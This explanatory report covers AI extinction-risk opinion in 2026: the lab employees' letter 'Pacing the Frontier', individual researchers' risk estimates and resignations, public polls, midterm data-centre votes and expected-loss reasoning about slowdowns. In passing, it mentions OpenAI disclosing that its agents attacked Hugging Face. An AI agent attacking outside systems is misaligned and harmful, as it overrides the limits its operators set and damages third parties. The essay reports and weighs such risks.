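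Two years earlier, employees were still asking for the freedom to say such things. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that June, current and former staff of frontier labs listed risks from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies*, they wanted companies to drop agreements that stop staff from criticising them, promise not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns, support an anonymous channel for warnings, and allow open criticism.

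A commentator in *The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, was disappointed that the signers worried about an agreement not to criticise a company when they could have been explaining the dangers. That seems a little unfair, since such an agreement also makes it hard to explain what the company is doing wrong. But the signers did leave out how likely they thought extinction was.

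### What employees signed in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond what people can understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

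The letter's signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". The L.A. Times later described the letter as urging the government to coordinate a global slowdown, which is more than the signers asked for.

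A GitHub user saved the list of signers on launch day. That copy, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 of them:

| Company | Signers on launch day | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No figure |
| Others | 18 | No figure |

By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed the open letter, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed by dividing slightly higher counts from that evening by the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces these shares in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and adds that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. The Google share is probably too high, because Trask seems to have compared signers from all of Google with the staff of Google DeepMind alone.

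About 90% of people at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI hadn't signed the letter, but they didn't necessarily oppose it. Across the three companies, about 4% of staff signed. If one in ten of those who agreed with the letter signed it, 40% of staff agreed with it, and if half of them signed, only 8% did. So support was at least a few per cent, but the signatures are little help in estimating how much higher it was.

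Signing the letter also involved little defiance of employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, Amodei signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI endorsed it cautiously, saying only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Google gave Metz and Ghaffary a general statement about building AI safely for *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

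One of his readers contrasts the letter with the one OpenAI's staff wrote to pressure the board into bringing back Altman. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* put pressure on the government instead, with their managers' support. Their letter is good evidence that staff at rival companies share a concern, but it is little evidence of how much staff and managers disagree.

### The signers disagree with one another

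The personal comments that seventy people added on launch day range widely. A manager at Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal". A researcher who trains models at OpenAI was afraid of every path that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. But another Anthropic employee, Jeremy Hadfield, didn't think the pace was "yet dangerous", and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. An OpenAI robotics employee wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.

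Several signers also worried about how AI development might be slowed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text does not call for a pause. Even so, Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that pacing AI could do more harm than good if governments did it carelessly. He signed because he would prefer a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, thinks many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in too few hands.

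Mowshowitz says the organisers deliberately left the dangers vague so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of them, and he thinks they were right to do so. Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the statement existed but criticised its "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. His comparison is a fair criticism of the wording, but the vagueness also limits what anybody can infer from the signatures, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign as comfortably as someone who puts it at 50%.

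### What individuals said in September

Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda all signed the July letter. Six weeks later, Coxon resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic.

His criticism was narrower than many headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that the researcher called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they work under, not fake, and said private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to develop such systems. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, puts the thread's reach at 169 million views, 28 times that of Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. The larger audience isn't evidence that more insiders were worried.

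Other people then gave their own views, in posts or in video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published on a site called frominside.ai:

| Person | Position | What they said | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | People building AI believe it "could kill us all"; no probability | By the end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% that AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
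| Samuel Marks | Anthropic | Extinction or something similarly bad could happen; no probability | In the next few years |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% that AI leads to human extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% that humanity goes extinct | None reported |

None of these estimates, as the press reported them, came with conditions such as how fast AI improves or what governments do. Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job, gave the most specific estimate. He added that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one.

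Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. It is a ridiculously high level of danger, but an ordinary answer for an AI researcher. About half of respondents to AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 gave at least 10%, though the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Hubinger's estimate is more unusual because it covers only extinction within ten years.

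A less dramatic statement may be better evidence that views are changing. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), citing CNN, reports that hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure". Clark gave no probability, but he said his mind was changing, whereas a high estimate from someone who has worried for years isn't evidence of a change.

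The sharpest disagreement with the companies was over whether they could stop. *Pacing the Frontier* rests on the idea that nobody can safely slow down alone. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate this problem, and that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Coxon thinks that the Hugging Face attack has made agreements between American labs more viable, but that preventing a global race may take a temporary ban on improving models. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so the dispute at Anthropic, at least, was mostly about what to do.

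### Insiders who aren't worried

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works for the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and advises OpenAI as a member of its Frontier Risk Council, rejects the extinction arguments outright. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, he says that they "don't really hold water", that they are "sci-fi", and that they appeal to the labs because they help recruit a certain kind of person. Other security specialists took a milder line in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, arguing that the incidents so far call for tighter oversight, not panic.

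Coxon has since admitted that he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity, which gives some support to critics such as Marcus.

Guerrero-Saade's point about recruitment is relevant even to people who reject his conclusion. If fear of superintelligence attracts people to the labs, many employees were worried before they arrived, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence of what they have learned there. They are also less likely to be insincere, since the fear would attract only people who felt it.

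Employees who share his doubts have little reason to speak. People don't resign because they think the danger is too small, and a researcher who publicly defends the work can expect readers to suspect that their salary has influenced their view. In The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon says that many people at OpenAI haven't fully grasped the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understand them. The difference in signing rates between the two companies fits his description. But some of those people at OpenAI may have considered the arguments and found them unconvincing, which would look much the same to Coxon.

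Lab employees also protest other harms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a campaign for limits on military AI. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, Alex Turner left Google DeepMind because of its Pentagon deal, while Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety. A count of resignations therefore includes people who left over different worries.

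### Are they more afraid in private?

Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Marks supports part of this in The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”*, where he says more senior employees are generally more concerned. Both men have worked with such people, but neither gives names or numbers.

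Employees have reasons to keep quiet. Some told Palisade that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, 267 hid their names, although two of the largest employers supported the letter. They may have feared their managers, or just not wanted strangers and journalists to contact them.

However, the companies' public statements are already alarming. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If its leaders are hiding something worse, it must be about how likely the catastrophe is or how soon it could come. Private conversations aren't a perfect guide to belief either, because someone surrounded by worried colleagues may exaggerate their fear to fit in.

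A proper test would be an anonymous survey of a random sample of lab staff, using a question that executives have also answered publicly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes too few lab employees to provide such a test. For now, Coxon's claim is plausible but rests on very few witnesses.

### Who ends up being heard

Palisade acknowledges the bias in its videos. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade also broadly shares Coxon's views. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews, and only one of those 12 people had worked at Anthropic.

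A sample like this can't show how common a view is. By Trask's count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have about 26,000 staff. If 1% of them put the chance of extinction above 10%, that would be about 260 people, more than 20 times as many as Palisade needed. The videos could look the same if the share were 50%. The survey results for AI researchers in general make 1% hard to believe, but the labs also employ salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, whom nobody surveyed.

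Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. That is good advice, but outside critics may be biased too, if their reputations depend on the danger being real or on its being nonsense.

Resignations don't reveal much about the people who stay, either. If the most frightened employees leave, those who remain will be calmer on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. But fear can keep people in their jobs. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk, while Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

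## What does the public think, and where does it differ from experts and labs?

Pollsters ask the public whether AI is moving too fast, whether it will do more harm than good and whether it worries them, but rarely how likely human extinction is. In 2026 most Americans answered pessimistically, but their answers are hard to compare with the median AI researcher's 10% estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe. The fairest comparison comes from a pair of surveys in which the Pew Research Center asked AI experts and ordinary adults the same questions. The two groups disagreed sharply about AI's benefits but hardly at all about regulation.

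### What Americans say they fear

In late September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. These results come from a poll of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

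About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But about as many said the same about protecting workers, and people could rate every goal as important, so the poll doesn't show which goal they would put first. "Human control" can also mean different things, from preventing a machine takeover to having a person read job applications. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and that people were more open to this kind of help than to AI deciding alone.

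CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a poll of 2,051 adults taken between 16 and 18 September 2026. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people misusing them. When a team at University College London asked AI researchers for their biggest worry, the researchers also named misuse more often than AI models acting on their own.

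In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 51% of AI researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe in December 2024. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% would probably call it unlikely, and the researchers' questions also covered permanent disempowerment, which should have raised their answers. The public is therefore probably more pessimistic, but it's unclear by how much, because "somewhat likely" could mean 20% to one person and 60% to another. Some people may also have picked it just because it was a mild answer to a question they had never considered.

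Polls about speed are easy to misread too. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, writes that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", but AP-NORC had asked only whether it was developing too fast. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a slowdown, for instance because China might not join it. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). That question at least gave people a reason to prefer speed, but few people would say they were against being careful.

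### Has the public become more worried since 2023?

Bentley University and the polling company Gallup have asked Americans every year since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. In 2023, 40% said that it does. The figure fell to 31% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that it has now risen back to nearly 40%.

Pew has a similar series on whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then hardly changed, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

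The public and AI researchers changed their minds at different times. In the year after ChatGPT appeared, the public became much more concerned, while researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. In 2024, researchers became slightly more worried, while the public became, if anything, a little calmer. Their views should have moved more closely together if both groups were reacting to the same evidence about the same danger. The public was probably reacting to AI's arrival in schools, offices and the news, which has little to do with the risk of extinction.

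It is harder to tell whether the incidents of summer 2026 frightened people. Three polls that year asked about the pace of AI:

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov | May | 71% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% |

These polls don't reliably show whether the attack on Hugging Face changed how many people think AI is advancing too quickly. The February result, from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), is almost the same as AP-NORC's September result, which suggests that the attack had no effect. But 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75% and AP-NORC's only to 65%, which suggests that the attack reassured people. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans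 say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a May figure that is higher than both, so differences between pollsters may be larger than any real change.

Middle answers also make polls about harm hard to compare. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI would harm society more than help it. Bentley and Gallup found that nearly 40% said so, but they also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

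A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) shows how much this can matter. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Center asked 1,330 adult citizens how AI would affect the United States over the next ten years. Of these, 42% expected a negative effect, 17% a positive one and 32% an equal mix, and 9% weren't sure. Among the 59% who took a side, 71% were negative. The same opinions could therefore produce a headline that 42% of Americans expect harm from AI, or that 71% do if it counts only those who took a side. The rise from Gallup's "nearly four in ten" to NBC's "two thirds" is not reliable evidence of a trend.

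Questions that pollsters repeat word for word are better evidence, and in 2026 they suggest that the public is becoming more negative about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that more people than before thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and in education, even though more people were using it.

### Where experts and the public disagree

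Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024, and published the results in April 2025. It found the experts mainly through recent AI conferences. Most of the questions were identical for both groups, so differences in wording can't explain the gaps between their answers.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
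| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

The gaps run from 25 to 52 percentage points on the first four questions, but are only two points on the last two. Experts who expect a lot of good from AI evidently don't conclude that companies should be free to do as they like.

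Pew's 58% comes from a question about which of two future mistakes worried people more, although RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes this group as thinking the government has "not gone far enough". Annenberg asked about what the government had done so far, and 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought it had done too little to regulate AI.

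None of the questions in the table is about extinction, so the table doesn't show whether experts and the public disagree about it. An expert can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a substantial chance of catastrophe, as many of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed do. The experts Pew surveyed also aren't the people who run the labs.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public also expect less AI progress than experts do on most questions. This weakens the idea that ordinary people fear AI because films have led them to expect superintelligence very soon.

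### Why would people expect less from AI but fear it more?

It is consistent to expect less progress in AI, less benefit and more harm, because many of the harms people worry about don't require much more progress. A company can replace its call centre with a mediocre chatbot, and a scammer can already fake a relative's voice. The largest benefits experts talk about, such as cures for diseases, mostly depend on AI getting better. Someone who thinks AI will stay roughly as good as it is today should therefore expect most of the everyday harms and few of the largest benefits.

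Experts and the public also differ in what they stand to gain from AI. Three quarters of the experts, whose careers depend on AI, expected it to benefit them personally. According to Semafor's account of the Bentley–Gallup poll, nearly eight in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly. A person could agree with the experts about the technology and still expect the benefits to go to someone else.

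Unfamiliarity with AI explains less of the gap between the public and experts. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 23% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 34% a negative one, compared with 11% and 46% of people who don't use it. Even heavy users, then, are more likely to expect harm than benefit. If everybody felt as they do, the share of optimists would rise only from 17% to 23%, still far below the 56% among Pew's experts. This comparison is rough, because Pew asked about the next 20 years and Annenberg about the next ten. People who already like AI are also more likely to use it a lot, so persuading sceptics to use it might have an even smaller effect.

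### The public and the people who run the labs

Lab leaders such as Hassabis, Musk and Amodei expect far more from AI than the public does, and they fear it because they think it will become extremely capable. Much of the public's worry comes from distrust of the people who will use AI, so the two groups can mean different dangers when they call it dangerous.

If the lab leaders are right about the pace of progress, the public is underestimating AI's benefits and its worst dangers. It is hard to predict whether people would feel better or worse about AI if they came to agree with the lab leaders. At the Harvard event, people new to the arguments became more worried, but they heard mostly from one side. Quinnipiac found in March that a slight majority of Americans already thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

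The two groups are closer on what to do, at least in general terms. According to CBS News, most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Amodei and Altman also want a slower pace, but LeCun and Huang are much further from majority opinion.

But the public doesn't share one of Amodei's main reasons for opposing a pause, which is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Slightly fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to prioritise competing with China, while far more wanted it to protect workers. Americans also doubt that anybody will carry out the policies they want. In June 2026, CBS News found that most didn't think the government would ensure AI is used appropriately.

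### Democrats, Republicans and the young

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control, workers and innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with other countries, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

Democrats and Republicans differ less about AI's effects than about its pace. In the Annenberg survey, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, a gap of seven points, compared with 22 points on pace. One possible reason is that answers about pace partly reflect views of Donald Trump, who has opposed slowing AI down. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI and 67% disapproved. When asked which party would do a better job, 23% said the Democrats,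 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

Young adults are more negative than their elders:

| Age | Expect a positive effect in ten years | Expect a negative effect | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 9% | 53% | 222 |
| 30–49 | 20% | 47% | 523 |
| 50–64 | 16% | 36% | 291 |
| 65 and over | 21% | 32% | 290 |

These figures are from Annenberg's survey in February and March 2026. The youngest group in the sample is small, so its percentages could be off by about seven points, but other pollsters have found the same pattern. Nearly half of adults under 30 told Bentley and Gallup that AI does more harm than good. AP-NORC found that 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of people aged 60 or over.

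This is surprising because young adults use AI more than older people, and heavy users are generally more hopeful about it. Concern about jobs may be part of the explanation. Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs in Quinnipiac's poll, and people at the start of their careers have the most to lose if employers stop hiring beginners. This also fits the wider pattern of people worrying more about AI's effects on their own lives than about its threat to humanity.

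### Did fear of AI move votes in November 2026?

People can be frightened of AI and still vote on other issues, such as food prices. Just before the US midterm elections on 3 November, only 3% of voters in an NBC News poll said the most important issue facing the country was AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. But in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

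Both results can be true because the pre-election poll made people choose one issue, while the exit poll let them call any number of issues important. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 people in which the economy and the state of democracy came first for most voters. About four in ten of them said they had voted partly to express opposition to Trump. This makes it hard to accept one investment analyst's view, quoted via Reuters in the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on the president.

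The clearest evidence comes from local ballot measures that dealt only with data centres. Voters decided 41 of them in ten states, including 21 in Ohio, and most proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter rules. Opponents of data centres lost only one of these votes by the Free Press Journal's count and two according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). These places aren't typical, since a town is more likely to hold such a vote if a developer wants to build there. But 76% of voters in the national exit poll also said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

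It is much less clear that the issue changed who won. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Democrats who campaigned partly on halting construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, but Democrats did well generally that night. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, notes that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. The Republican governor of Texas, for example, had said the state would stop issuing permits, but he still lost. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try the issue.

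None of this is strong evidence of how much the public worries about extinction. Voters' main complaint about data centres is that they may raise electricity bills, according to Reason, and CBS News had earlier found concern about the environment and local resources. Opposition is somewhat connected to wider fears, since CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good are more opposed to having a data centre nearby. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, said data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as the cost of energy. People can vote against a data centre near home, but nobody has yet worked out how many did so over their bills and how many over the risk to humanity.

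Campaign groups funded largely by the technology industry also fought over AI regulation. Public First, which wants stricter rules and whose funders include Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won (59%). Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85%). NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that voters preferred lighter rules.

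The groups opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him and its rival spent only $8 million to defeat him. Polls show strong support for regulation, but that evidently doesn't guarantee that its best-known advocates win elections.

### Americans are more worried than most

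Pew asked people in 25 countries in the spring of 2025 whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Concern was most common in the United States and Italy, at 50%, while only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited. South Korea is rich and uses a great deal of AI, so wider use doesn't inevitably make people more afraid. Still, no more than about three in ten people in any country were mainly excited.

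The polling company Ipsos found even larger differences in 2024, when it asked people in 32 countries whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed and in Indonesia 80%, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Between 2022 and 2024 the share who agreed rose by ten points in Germany and France and by four in the United States, so some of the most sceptical countries were becoming more positive before American opinion worsened again.

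Confidence in government may explain some of these differences. In Pew's survey, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. People who expect their government to deal with problems have less reason to fear a new technology, even if they think it is as powerful as others do. Neither survey asked about extinction or loss of control, so a Chinese or Korean respondent who sees mostly benefits in AI products could still think the chance of catastrophe is high. So could many of the experts in Pew's American survey.

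## Does disagreement about the odds lead to disagreement about what to do?

Hanania's reader argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. If that is right, people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still support the same law, and governments could act without waiting for experts to agree on a number.

The argument rests on expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so a 2% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 17% chance is an expected loss of 1.36 billion. Governments would go to great lengths to prevent either. More precisely, a measure is worth taking if

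p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is the loss, and C is what the measure costs. Two people with different values of p will make the same choice if C is small enough.

So it isn't enough that extinction would be terrible. The measure also has to reduce the risk, rivals mustn't cancel out its effect, and what is given up has to be small compared with the benefit, including any good that AI would have done in the meantime. And the person who says 2% must not have reached that number by assuming that governments will take the measure anyway.

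In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider a 10% chance of extinction. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This comparison is a strong reason to do something about AI, but a weaker reason for the worldwide halt they propose, because nuclear safety rules still allow reactors to operate.

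*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the argument into an economic model. In the model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if its probability were only 1%. The paper uses 1% to represent LeCun's view, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as less than 0.01%.

The planner is so cautious partly because extra wealth matters less as people get richer. The model's baseline risk aversion is 1.5, which in economists' usual formula makes the value of consuming an amount c equal to −2/√c. Raising consumption from 1 to 100 raises this value from −2 to −0.2, and no amount of wealth can raise it above zero. So even growth of 30% a year, which the model assumes advanced AI would bring, adds only a limited amount of value to weigh against losing everything.

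The model also assumes that the money removes all of the risk, since it compares risky AI with a future in which abundance is certain. The 10% is therefore what complete safety would be worth, which nobody can guarantee. A government deciding how much to spend on today's safety research would need to know how much risk that research removes.

### When 2% and 17% lead to the same choice

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so each year of delay would result in six million more deaths. Ana puts the chance of extinction at 2% and Ben puts it at 17%, but they agree about everything else.

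| Measure | Lives lost to delay | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved, Ana (2%) | Expected lives saved, Ben (17%) | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that delay AI by a month | 0.5 million | 10% | 16 million | 136 million | Both |
| Ten-year halt in every country | 60 million | 25% | 40 million | 340 million | Only Ben |
| Ten-year halt in one country | 60 million | 1% | 1.6 million | 13.6 million | Neither |

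The audits are worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above about 0.06%, so Ana and Ben both want them. The worldwide halt is worthwhile only above 3%, so only Ben supports it. Both oppose a halt in one country, although Ben still thinks extinction is more than eight times as likely as Ana does.

Either of them could also change sides on the worldwide halt without changing their odds. The table counts only people who are alive now. If Ana also counts future people who would never be born, four billion of them would bring her to the break-even point, and any more would make her support the halt. If AI would prevent 60% of deaths instead of 10%, 360 million people would die because of the halt, and Ben would oppose it.

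### Delay, rivals and measures that backfire

Another comment on Hanania's article says it is a mistake to accept the risk because the benefits could be huge. An AI clever enough to cure all diseases would also be much more capable of killing everyone, so the commenter expects that either people die or not much changes. The commenter seems right that the same abilities could produce both results, but that doesn't make very good futures unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected rapid progress to add ten years to life expectancy, and its median expert gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in a similarly fast scenario. If those estimates are right, delaying AI would also delay substantial benefits.

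Some measures could increase the risk, and a person with a higher estimate of the risk has more reason to oppose them. The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed about automated AI research most often worried about concentrated power and about fast progress out of public view. They suggested different remedies, and some explained why a remedy might do more harm than the problem. A single secret government project, for instance, might end the race between companies but would concentrate power and hide the work from everyone else.

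The best-known objection to a slowdown is that rivals would carry on. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration answers calls for a pause by saying that "the Chinese won't pause". Scher and colleagues, who are among the strongest supporters of a halt, accept much of this objection. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a pause by both countries would probably gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

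This is a good objection to one country stopping alone, but not to the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, which inspectors can verify. The administration's answer doesn't settle whether China would sign such an agreement.

Low forecasts that already include precautions cause a different problem. Suppose Ana gives 2% because she sees an 80% chance of strict rules, which would bring the risk down to 0.5%, and thinks it would be 8% without them:

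0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%.

Ana thinks the rules lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points, far more than her overall estimate of 2% suggests, so anyone who quoted that 2% as a reason not to regulate would have misunderstood her. If Ben thinks the risk is 17% with or without rules, he thinks they don't reduce it at all.

### What AI researchers want

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. But 72% wanted more or much more AI safety research. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had also found that researchers were divided about speed but broadly agreed that there should be more safety research.

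Researchers' odds explain only part of the division over speed. In the same survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. If the people who answered the two questions were similar, at least a third of that group, or 17% of researchers, didn't choose a slower pace. They may think that slowing down wouldn't help, or that AI's benefits are worth the risk. Some may not have connected the two answers.

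The 72% probably includes many people who aren't worried about extinction at all, because at least 21% of researchers must have wanted more safety research while putting the chance of extinction below 10%. Support for such research was already 47% in 2016, and 68% in the survey described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That survey defined AI safety to include making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which even someone who finds the idea of an AI takeover ridiculous would want. Researchers also have very little to lose from more safety research, which may even fund their next project, but they could lose a good deal if AI development slowed.

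Support for slowing down varies with the question asked. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers said that developers shouldn't build AI as quickly as possible, and 29% said they should. Among the 103 researchers in Cybernews' October 2026 poll, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace, according to Playtech. Together, 55% favored slowing or pausing, but with so few respondents the true share could easily be below half. The question also covered only the most advanced systems, so the result isn't good evidence that researchers have changed their minds since 2024. The American public is less divided. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown good and 13% called it bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

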